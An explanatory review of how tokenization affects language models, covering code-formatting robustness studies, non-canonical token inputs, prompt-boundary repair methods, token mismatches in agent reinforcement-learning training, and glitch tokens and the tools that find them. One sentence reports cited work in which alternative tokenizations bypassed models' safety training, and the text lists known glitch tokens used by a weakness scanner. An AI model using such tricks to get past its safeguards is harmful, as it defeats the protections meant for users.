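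The broadest spacing rule hurt Llama-8B most, cutting its accuracy on Java input from 43.15% to 34.88%, a net loss of 64 of the 774 tasks. Among the narrower rules, models were most sensitive to a space after a dot, inside empty brackets or before a semicolon.

| Model | Naming sensitivity (%) | Spacing sensitivity (%) | Change in Java accuracy under the broadest spacing rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
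| Llama-3B | 11.48 | 10.22 | −6.07 |
| Llama-8B | 10.68 | 10.99 | −8.27 |
| Llama-70B | 9.43 | 8.51 | −0.39 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 7.73 | 7.07 | +0.52 |
| Qwen-7B | 7.95 | 8.87 | −1.29 |
| Qwen-32B | 8.27 | 5.71 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-1.3B | 9.88 | 8.36 | −4.52 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 8.95 | 8.71 | −4.91 |
| DeepSeek-33B | 8.95 | 6.26 | −1.03 |

The largest model in each series was the least sensitive to spacing, losing about one point or less under the rule that made Llama-8B lose eight. For naming, the differences between sizes were not statistically significant, and sensitivity rose slightly with size in the Qwen models.

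Li and colleagues also report that Qwen-32B's answers flipped up to 60% of the time under a single rule. The model's rate over all rules was 6.09%, so the 60% figure probably comes from a rule that altered only a few programs in one benchmark.

### Names cut into different fragments

A rewrite can change how the tokenizer splits a name. Li and colleagues call the pieces, leaving out any spaces and underscores, fragments. The fragments of `sortedLst` are `sorted`, `L` and `st`, while those of `sorted_lst` are `sorted` and `lst`. They compared programs in which the fragments of at least one name changed with programs in which no name's fragments changed.

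Programs with changed fragments flipped more often for all nine models, under both kinds of rule. Under the naming rules, DeepSeek-33B had a sensitivity of 10.82% with changed fragments and 6.61% without, and Qwen-32B had 10.57% and 6.58%. Splitting names into more pieces also seemed to matter. In 14 of 18 comparisons, programs whose names only split further flipped more often than programs whose fragments only merged, though the merged groups were small.

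Programs whose fragments changed flipped more often than the others. This is the paper's best evidence that tokenization itself matters, but the effect accounts for a minority of the flips. If the programs with changed fragments had flipped only as often as the others, Qwen-32B's sensitivity would have been 6.58% instead of 8.27% for naming, and 5.09% instead of 5.71% for spacing.

Even that difference may overstate the effect. A longer program has more places where a rule applies, so it is more likely to contain a changed fragment, but it also receives more edits of every other kind. Li and colleagues do not adjust for program length. On the other hand, programs with unchanged fragments still had other new tokens, such as a separate `␣:⏎`, so tokenization may also have caused their flips.

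### What the hidden states can show

Li and colleagues looked for the origin of the problem in Qwen-32B's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. For every rewritten spot, they compared the vectors at its last token before and after the rewrite using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

The similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output. But it stayed low in the middle layers for a space inside `()` and for a space between `)` and a dot. The differences between the before and after vectors in a middle layer formed separate clusters for different rules. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in the early layers, where tokens do not line up with grammatical units.

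The low similarity at the input is weak evidence that the early mismatch causes errors. In the `.factorial` example, the last token is `ial` before the rewrite and `␣factorial` after it. These are different rows of the table of vectors, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar, whether or not the model later makes a mistake. The rise in similarity in the middle layers suggests that the model largely recovers the common meaning. Li and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch causes errors. To do so, they would have had to replace the vector from after the rewrite with the one from before it and check whether that corrects the answer.

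### Unfamiliar tokens or rare text

Each rewrite changes the program's characters as well as its tokens, and the new character sequences are usually rarer. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for the original and rewritten forms of some of the spacing rules.

| Original and rewritten form | Language | Original | Rewritten | Times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `).` and `) .` | Java | 78.9 million | 45,700 | about 1,700 |
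| `()` and `( )` | Python | 78.1 million | 71,700 | about 1,100 |
| `()` and `( )` | Java | 144 million | 195,000 | about 740 |
| `);` and `) ;` | Java | 161 million | 924,000 | about 170 |
| `))` and `) )` | Java | 102 million | 3.4 million | 30 |
| `.name` and `. name` | Java | 175 million | 45.9 million | about 4 |
| `.name` and `. name` | Python | 107 million | 40.6 million | about 3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models do worse on the rewritten code because such code is rare in their training data. This is plausible, but it competes with their main conclusion, because a model that read single characters would also have seen `( )` far less often than `()` and might also handle it worse. Unusual spacing may also be more common in careless code, which a model could have learned to continue just as carelessly.

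Rarity does not predict which rules do the most harm. The rarest form in the table, `) .`, lowered average Java accuracy by only 0.16 points, while the least rare, a space after a dot, lowered it by 1.15 points. This seems to favour tokenization as the explanation, since a space after a dot often changes how the tokenizer splits the name that follows. But this form may be much rarer in code than the table suggests, because the search probably also counted many sentence breaks in English comments. The rules also differ in how many places they alter, which makes any ranking hard to interpret.

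The GitHub search did not cover the naming rules, so rarity is even harder to judge for them. One group of Java benchmarks had snake_case names left over from being translated from Python, and Li and colleagues converted them to camelCase before testing. For those tasks, the rule that turns camelCase into snake_case restores the published names, which the models may have seen in training. Models were relatively insensitive to this rule, and their average accuracy rose by 0.19 points.

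Removing spaces also changes many of a program's tokens, but evidently this need not lower accuracy. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) stripped all optional spaces, line breaks and indentation from code in four languages and asked ten models to fill in a missing middle part. This cut the number of input tokens by 24.5%, but on average the models solved about as many tasks as before. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% with normal formatting and 80.0% without.

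Pan and colleagues report accuracy, not the number of flips, so their result is compatible with the sensitivities in TokDrift. Oddly, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 dropped when they removed only one kind of formatting, such as indentation, even though removing all three kinds changes more of the text. Partly formatted code may be less common in the model's training data than fully compact code.

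*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models on code in SystemVerilog, a language for describing computer chips. Adding brackets that did not change the code's meaning turned 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct answers into wrong ones, and 27.0% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's. The study could not determine whether tokenization, learned habits of code style or something else was responsible.

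TokDrift has the same limitation. It shows that the models' answers depend on spacing and naming, which is useful to know whatever the cause, but this evidence doesn't fully support its call for tokenizers that follow the grammar of code. To separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the characters, an experiment has to change the tokens while keeping every character the same.

### The missing control

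Some of the flips may have occurred with almost any change to the prompt, not just a change to spacing or names. When a model always writes the most probable token, and two candidates have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, almost any change can reverse their order, and the rest of the program may then turn out differently. Li and colleagues report no control for this, such as a reworded instruction or an added comment that changes about as many tokens as the rewrite.

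*Compared to What?* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions altered a model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing the questions without changing any facts altered it in 14.1%. The gender result was therefore almost indistinguishable from a general sensitivity to wording. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical dataset with a paraphrase control, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The paper still found gender bias in a dataset of occupational biographies after applying the control. It recommends that the paraphrase change the same percentage of tokens as the edit under test, because larger edits generally change a model's output more often.

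Newer models are also unstable in this way. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of ordinary exam and trivia questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But its chance of answering an individual question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points on the benchmark where it changed most. For the least stable of the eight models tested, that average was 13.6 points.

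Zhang and colleagues first subtracted a noise floor, the change they would expect from repeated runs alone. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so changes in tokenization could not have caused the instability. The affected questions differed almost completely between models. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its performance would change, but not in which direction.

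These percentages are not comparable with TokDrift's because the tasks and measures differ, but they make it likely that some of the 8% to 9% is a general instability that any edit would reveal. The naming results fit this explanation best, with many flips and little net change in accuracy. General instability is a poor explanation for Llama-8B's net loss of 64 Java tasks, since random flips should go in both directions. The added spaces made the code harder for that model, whether because of the new tokens or because such text is rare.

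### Newer models and whole repositories

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on predicting what short Python functions return. When they replaced the names in each function with names from 50 popular Python projects, favouring the most frequent, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points. The new names did not suit their context, but they were common, so this test largely avoids the problem of rare names.

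When Spiess and colleagues changed the names in the code, most models' scores changed little, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%. GPT-5.2's score also fell, to 76.40%, when they restructured the code instead, for example by swapping the branches of a condition.

Renaming probably did not cause GPT-5.2's drop, because almost any change reduced its accuracy to between 75% and 80%. It scored 79.61% when only the functions' inputs changed, and 76.17% when the functions and inputs stayed the same but the prompt added instructions about data types and errors. The unusual result is the 99% on the unaltered benchmark, whose published questions may have been in the model's training data. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

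*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled test for coding agents. The researchers rewrote whole repositories without changing what the programs do and asked agents to fix real reported bugs in them. The agents combined four models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, with two harnesses, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. Each combination attempted each of 54 tasks from two benchmarks 20 times in the original repository and 20 times in rewritten versions, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the rewrites from ordinary variation between runs.

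The rewrites had a small effect on success rates. The rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Cost rose more consistently, by up to 22.9% on tasks the agents solved both before and after the rewrites.

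Tokenization is unlikely to explain most of these losses. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 points in OpenCode, although its tokenizer is the same in both. Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 of the agents' work logs. In one, a search for a keyword from the bug report returned unused strings that the rewrite had inserted. In another, an agent attributed a failed test to a piece of text that a rewrite had split in two, and submitted its incorrect fix. The failures they describe involve confusion about which code matters, not misread characters.

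Their rewrites included renaming variables, reordering conditions and adding unused code, but not changing spacing. Spiess and colleagues did not test spacing either, so neither study shows whether current models still have the trouble with `( )` that TokDrift found in models from 2023 and 2024. An automatic code formatter can turn `( )` back into `()` before a model reads the file. This restores both the common text and the common tokens, so it should help whether the trouble comes from the less common text or from its tokens.

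## Identical text cut into different tokens

An experimenter can run the comparison that TokDrift lacked by bypassing the encoder and giving a model non-canonical tokens, such as `f` `(` `)` `;` instead of the usual `f` `();`. The text stays the same, so rare spacing or an odd name cannot explain a change in the answer.

### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

*Broken Tokens?* reports this experiment on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning developers trained them on example requests and answers after the initial training on plain text. The researchers encoded the prompts of 20 benchmarks in two unusual ways. Random tokenization splits the canonical tokens further at random places, and character-level tokenization makes every character a separate token.

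Qwen2.5 kept an average of 93.4% of its normal score when the text was split into tokens at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Results on individual tests could differ a lot from these averages. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.8%, and OLMo 2's from 85.4% to 36.4%.

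Llama 3.1 lost 12% of its accuracy here when random splits changed tokens throughout the prompt. In TokDrift, a Llama model of the same size lost 19% on Java input with extra spaces around operators. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the larger drop in TokDrift suggests that the spaced-out code lowered accuracy partly because such code is rare.

On four tasks that the researchers built themselves, other tokens made Llama 3.1 better.

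| Task | Unusual tokens | Canonical (% correct) | Unusual (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | Digits in threes from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

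The arithmetic result is the clearest evidence so far that tokenization itself can cause errors. Llama 3.1 normally splits 8492079913 into `849` `207` `991` `3`. When numbers were instead split where the commas would go, as in `8` `492` `079` `913`, the same model's accuracy on the same digits almost doubled.

The gain on code is harder to explain. Choosing between four descriptions of a program doesn't obviously require knowledge of single letters, and the researchers report the gain for only one model. Reading prompts one character at a time also did not help with questions about letters in general. The same model lost 15.3 points that way on CUTE, which has many such questions.

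### The part played by instruction tuning

Models that have only been pretrained cope much worse. When given a request split into single-character tokens, they wrote answers that were very hard to read, with errors such as "haviin gauests at your hoome", and that only sometimes showed the model had understood the request. After instruction tuning, the models wrote normal English in canonical tokens.

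To find out why, the researchers trained a small Llama model on instructions in several ways. They scored its spelling by the share of words in its answers that were among the 10,000 most common in English. The score was 0.79 with the usual markers between request and answer, and 0.07 without any markers. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked, so good spelling depended mainly on marking the answer as a separate text from the request.

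*Broken Tokens?* proposes that models correctly identify a word split into unusual tokens but treat it as a misspelling. A model trained only to continue text then imitates the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model answers fluently however the request is written. Two tests on Llama 3.1 support this explanation. The model could repeat a word given in unusual tokens more than 90% of the time, before and after instruction tuning. But its accuracy in telling correctly spelled words in unusual tokens from real misspellings was close to the 50% expected from guessing, at 48.2% before instruction tuning and 55.8% after.

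For code, this is less reassuring than the benchmark scores. The prompt for the repetition test included an instruction to correct typos, so the test does not show that a model can copy such a word exactly. A model that mistakes a valid variable name for a typo might "correct" it.

### Other languages and badly cut words

The 20 benchmarks were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of each model's normal score.

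| Model | Test | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and its losses were about twice as large across the 27 languages as in English. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces. Most of the loss remained when they used only unusual tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length, so longer prompts were not the main reason for it.

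Languages whose words split into more tokens also tend to be rarer in training data, and Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate the two effects. Their result may still be relevant to code, where long invented names also split into many tokens, but neither study tested how well models write code after reading it in unusual tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite work in which alternative tokenizations bypassed models' safety training.

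Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more alarming conclusion with a different method. In *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, they wrote sentences that a tokenizer would cut in the wrong place. For example, they left out the space in "moves table", and the tokenizer produced `move` `stable`. They then asked questions that depended on the right reading. GPT-4o got 64% of the English questions wrong, and about a third of a larger Chinese set.

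These error rates do not measure the effect of tokenization. There were only 14 English sentences, and a person might also stumble over "movestable". For the Chinese set, Wang and colleagues kept questions that had already misled Qwen-7B. That model got 80% of them wrong, while the larger Qwen1.5-72B got 40% wrong. The two models share a Chinese vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues found the same wrong cuts for both on the questions that only the larger model answered correctly. A bad cut therefore makes a sentence harder to understand, but not impossible. A direct test would have given the models the same characters split into `moves` and `table`.

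### Prompts that end inside a token

In ordinary use the encoder produces canonical tokens, so models rarely receive anything else. An exception is a prompt that stops partway through what would normally be one token. Code editors often produce such prompts by requesting a completion while the programmer is still typing a name.

Suppose a programmer has typed `http:` and the tokenizer has a single token for `://`, which is likely for such a common string. The encoder splits the prompt into `http` and `:`. In the training data, web addresses began with `http` and `://`, so `//` almost never followed the token `:`. The model may therefore continue with something else, although the right continuation is obvious from the text.

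The correct probability follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(completion | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + completion) / P(text begins with prompt).

In an invented example, the token after `http` might be `://` in 90% of cases, `:` in 2%, and a token without a colon in the remaining 8%. Then 92% of texts that begin with `http` continue with a colon, and 90% continue with `://`. After `http:`, the probability of `//` should therefore be 90/92, or about 98%. But the prompt ends with the token `:`, so the model predicts from the 2% of cases with that token, where `//` did not follow.

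*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines the prompt-boundary problem by comparing two continuations that begin with the same characters. A model has the problem if moving those characters into the prompt changes how likely one continuation is relative to the other.

In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured an example in OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the model gave the token `␣world` a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gave `ld` only 0.05%, one-sixtieth as much, though both tokens complete the same text, "Hello world". The most likely continuation was `l` and then a comma, producing "Hello worl,".

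The problem is worse in code because a method name can be one long token. In one tokenizer that Hayase and colleagues mention, `.getElementById` is a single token. If a programmer stops at `document.getElem`, the encoder has to use other tokens for the unfinished name, and the rest of the name never follows those tokens in canonically tokenized text. GPT-4o's pattern reduces the problem by splitting names at capital letters, but a prompt can still end in the middle of `Element`.

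Indentation can also cause problems, because the GPT-4 pattern normally attaches the last space of an indent to the word that follows. If a prompt ends after four spaces, all four form one piece. When the encoder produces that piece, a word can follow it on the same line only after more whitespace, for example as `␣return`, which makes the indentation five spaces. A model may well write `return` without the extra space, but the encoder would not produce the resulting token sequence.

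Agents in a chat format have this problem less often than completion tools, because a special marker separates the request from the answer and no ordinary token can cross it. The problem can return when software determines part of the output, as in constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a required format.

### Token healing

Token healing is a simple repair that removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement token consistent with the removed text. For `http:`, it removes `:` and allows tokens that begin with a colon, so the model can generate the token `://`.

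Removing only the last token is not always enough. If the encoder splits `.getElem` into `.get` and `Elem`, removing `Elem` still leaves `.get`, so the model cannot produce the single token `.getElementById`. Other versions of the method remove more tokens. Hayase and colleagues compared them by cutting 100,000 documents at random places and having small models predict the next character.

| Method | English accuracy (%) | Extra tokens, English | Chinese accuracy (%) | Extra tokens, Chinese |
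|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5 | 0 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Remove one token (token healing) | 71.6 | 0.43 | 49.2 | 1.82 |
| Remove two tokens | 76.3 | 0.53 | 49.6 | 2.98 |
| Remove four tokens | 75.4 | 1.08 | 49.0 | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6 | 1.72 | 52.7 | 1.60 |

The number of extra tokens measures the average additional computation for each prediction. Token healing takes little extra computation and recovers most of the lost accuracy in English. Removing four tokens did slightly worse than removing two, probably because the model then often rebuilt the end of the prompt in a non-canonical way.

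### Sampling one byte at a time

Hayase and colleagues propose ByteSampler, a method that considers every canonical way to tokenize a text that begins with the prompt. The last token may extend beyond the prompt. For `http:`, the candidates include `http` `://` as well as `http` `:` followed by any token that can canonically come next. They do not include `http` `:` `//`. The method adds up the model's probabilities for all candidates with the same next byte. In the invented example, the slash would receive at least the 90% from `://`, out of a total of 92%.

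Listing every way to cover a 100-character prompt with tokens would take about 10³⁰ tokens of computation, which is infeasible. Two properties of BPE make the list short. First, a token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so non-canonical candidates are easy to discard. Second, text far enough from the end of the prompt has only one possible tokenization, so the candidates differ only in their last few tokens.

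An editor can use this method once, at the end of the prompt, and then generate whole tokens as usual. For the 100-character prompts, this took an average of 24.24 tokens of computation instead of 23.51. Producing the entire output byte by byte would take four to five times as many steps, because the model needs a step for roughly every byte, and English text averaged about 4.5 characters per token in this study.

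One reason to sample byte by byte is to combine models with different tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte predictions of three small models, and the combination beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks. But the models still process tokens internally, so sampling this way gives them no information about how their tokens are spelled. The method also ignores any probability that a model assigns to non-canonical token sequences, and it does not support some tokenizers, such as Gemma's.

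### An agent's own words, encoded again

Models can also write non-canonical tokens. In a single answer this is harmless to the user, who sees only the decoded text. But an agent's harness usually sends that text back with the next request, and the service encodes it again. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as `h` `aving` and later reads it as `hav` `ing`.

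vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of a widely used program for running language models, gives this mismatch its name. It also lists two causes that change the text itself. Templates, which arrange the messages of a conversation into one prompt, can differ between programs. And software that parses a tool call and writes it out again may change the spacing. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model writes `{"name":"bash"}` and later reads `{"name": "bash"}`. Some parsers also repair invalid JSON, so the model's mistake disappears from the record.

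A change in tokens alone probably matters little to an agent, since instruction-tuned models handle unusual tokens fairly well and re-encoding replaces them with canonical ones. Changes involving control markers, which have their own IDs and separate the parts of a conversation, are more serious. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes markers that leaked into the text of an answer. On the next turn the service encoded them as ordinary characters, so the malformed turn stayed malformed in every later request.

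### Why reinforcement learning needs the original tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores the attempts, for instance by running tests. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely, so the training software must have the exact tokens the model chose. If the model wrote `Hel` `lo` and the software has only the text "Hello", it will encode the text as the single token `Hello` and adjust the probability of that token, which the model did not choose.

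Many training methods also divide a token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio should be one if the model hasn't changed. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, states that a mismatch pushes the ratio away from one and can make the model worse. According to vLLM, correcting each token separately can't fix this because the two sequences don't match token by token.

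Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding a model's answer changes its tokens but not its text. They tested answers from four models to arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Tokens changed in up to 5.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and in at most 0.4% of answers from the other three. Even for that smallest model, the changes affected at most 0.08% of all tokens. Most changes merged tokens that the model had written separately, such as `Hel` and `lo`.

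Dong and Qin then tested how sensitive training is to such changes. They calculated one training step from the original tokens and another from the same answers with some tokens split in two. Splitting one token in 25 changed the step 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of answers would have. The effect is large, but one token in 25 is about fifty times the highest rate they found in practice.

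Full training runs gave a less certain result. In 14 of 18 pairs of runs, the model trained with a tenth of its tokens split was less accurate at the end than the one trained on the original tokens. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The runs therefore don't prove that changed tokens alone reduce accuracy, even at more than a hundred times the natural rate.

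The mismatch may affect coding agents more, because their conversations are longer and contain many tool calls. Parsing and rewriting changed the text of all nine tool calls that Dong and Qin constructed, so most of the mismatch in agent training may come from changed text rather than from different tokens for the same text.

### Passing token IDs along

The remedy is to save the token IDs when the model produces them and never reconstruct them from text. vLLM added an option that returns the IDs with each answer. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the training system keeps the IDs of all earlier turns and encodes only new messages, such as command output. The harness can still work with plain text if a server between it and the model stores the IDs, as LMSYS explains for the Miles system.

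Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *T1* to train an agent that runs shell commands, sometimes for 300 turns or more. The model contains many smaller networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The researchers also made training reuse the experts chosen during generation. Together, the two measures reduced the gap between the log-probabilities in generation and in training from 0.021 to 0.013. The paper does not report how much of this reduction came from the token IDs.

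Saved token IDs can also introduce an error if the software uses them only in training. Suppose the model wrote "having" as `h` `aving`, but read it as `hav` `ing` before its next answer. Restoring the original tokens in training would pair that next answer with a prompt the model never read. To avoid this, He and colleagues join two turns into one training example only if the tokens of the first turn reappear unchanged in the prompt of the second. Otherwise they start a new example.

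This takes extra computation because the software has to process the shared history again for each new example. When a coding agent was trained this way, only 36% of attempts remained a single example, and the average attempt was split into 2.4 examples. Different tokens were only one reason for the splits, since summaries of long conversations also break the sequence. The agent still improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Training can evidently succeed even when the service re-encodes text between turns, as long as each example contains the tokens the model actually read and wrote.

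## Glitch tokens: causes, detection and repair

Glitch tokens cause trouble even when the encoder tokenizes text as it should. A model may fail to repeat such a token, or may answer as if the user had typed something else. By contrast, instruction-tuned models handle familiar text fairly well when an experimenter splits it into unusual tokens.

A single space can determine whether a prompt contains a glitch token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports how OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 answered a question about the game studio Nitrome with and without a space after "The". With the space, the tokenizer split the name into `Nit` and `rome`, and the model answered sensibly. Without it, the tokenizer produced the single token `TheNitrome`, and the model wrote about curry.

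*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to programming. A model described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. The spelling without the space matters in code because the icon library Font Awesome publishes its packages under that name.

### How a vocabulary gets tokens the model hardly knows

Glitch tokens occur mainly because developers train the tokenizer and the model on different data. They build the vocabulary from a sample of text, then train the model on a corpus that they may have filtered or replaced since. A string that was common in the sample but is rare in the corpus has its own token, but the model is rarely trained on it.

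The best-known glitch token is ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, the name of a Reddit user who often posted in a forum where people count upwards together. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for the whole name, and another, ` davidjl`, for the beginning of another forum user's name. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that posts on LessWrong first described such tokens, which made GPT-2 and GPT-J produce unexpected and inaccurate output.

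Some early glitch tokens came from code. The program garak, which scans models for weaknesses, asks a model to repeat a list of known glitch tokens. The list includes `EngineDebug`, ` strutConnector` and the JSON fragment `":""},{"`.

BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens in one vocabulary to single documents in the tokenizer's published training data. One document repeated filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another contained encoded binary data and produced the token `BjKPZFq`. `Ostschwizertütsch`, a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

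The tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) calls them polluted tokens and reports that GPT models do not understand them. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) shows how ordinary words can combine into such a token. 菲律宾 means "the Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but together they refer to an online gambling brand. If a sample contains enough advertisements for the brand, BPE merges the two words into one token. If developers then remove the advertisements from the model's training data, the model rarely sees that token.

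Merging also leaves rarely used tokens in the vocabulary, because BPE keeps the short tokens that it joins into longer ones. In the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, `rastructure` is an intermediate step in forming `Infrastructure`. In canonically tokenized text, it appears alone only where it can't be merged into a longer token, for example after an unusual misspelling, so more training data of the usual kind would hardly help the model learn it.

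Errors in preparing the data can also create glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found tokens such as `nConsequently` and `nInterestingly` in one vocabulary and suspect that software had mishandled line breaks. Programmers write a line break inside a string as `\n`, so losing the backslash would attach the "n" to the next word.

### What the vectors reveal

A token that never occurs in training leaves a trace in the table of vectors. At each training step, a common type of optimizer updates a token's vector e as follows:

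e ← (1 − ηλ)e − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient computed from the current data, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the token is absent from the data and the model uses a separate table for its output, g is zero for the token's vector. Weight decay then shrinks the vector to (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its original length after n steps. If ηλ is 0.00001, for example, 200,000 steps reduce the vector to about 14% of its original length.

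Land and Bartolo first check the tokens' vectors for signs of under-training to find candidates. They then prompt the model to produce each candidate and confirm it as under-trained only if the model gives it a very low probability. Checking the vectors takes little computation, and it limits the slower prompting test to a small part of the vocabulary.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, about 936 tokens have unusually short vectors. Nearly all are reserved control markers or single bytes, including the bytes 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8. Ordinary text probably never produces these tokens, so checking vector length does find untrained tokens here, but most of them are harmless.

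The gambling and pornography phrases, by contrast, have some of the longest vectors of any tokens outside plain English text. Nobody has explained this convincingly. If the phrases had been absent from training, weight decay should have shrunk their vectors too. GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, identified one of them as Chinese text about watching something and could list some of its characters, so the phrase must have appeared in its training data, though perhaps only a few times.

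Among the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, those that GPT models translated correctly tended to have more search results on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). Some repositories contain spam, and others contain lists of phrases for moderation software to block. The models may have seen these phrases on GitHub, but phrases that are common there may be common everywhere.

Another of GPT-5's failures shows how a model can learn a token's meaning without its spelling. When asked to repeat ауааԥсыра, the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people", which is close in meaning but shares none of the characters. For an agent copying a name from a file, a mistake like this would be worse than an obvious failure, because the result might look plausible.

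### Finding glitch tokens by their effects

The direct way to find glitch tokens is to test the model on every entry in its vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues introduced the three tests that most later work uses. The model must repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and give its length. They tested seven models, which use three vocabularies totaling 182,517 tokens, and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%.

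The result depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang, Meng and colleagues only asked Llama 2 to repeat its tokens, and it failed on 6,425 of 32,000, or 20%. Li, Liu and colleagues included Llama 2 among the seven models they tested, but their prompts contained three worked examples and the beginning of the answer. These additions probably prevented many failures caused by misreading the request rather than by the token itself.

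Several methods avoid testing the whole vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens have embedding vectors that cluster together, so their tool GlitchHunter tests groups of neighbouring tokens. It needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. Zhang, Meng and colleagues' tool GlitchProber records the model's internal activity for a small labelled sample of tokens and trains a classifier to recognize the pattern that glitch tokens produce. In Llama 2, this activity differed most between glitch and normal tokens in the later layers.

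*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. If the model gives one token a probability of 98% and two others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.16 bits. If eight tokens are equally likely, it is 3 bits. GlitchMiner uses gradients, which estimate how the entropy would change with a different token, to choose which nearby tokens to test next. The conference version of *GlitchMiner* (2026) reports that it beat earlier methods in accuracy and number of queries on ten models from five families. A model that is confident of a wrong answer has low entropy, however, so this signal alone could miss some of the most misleading tokens.

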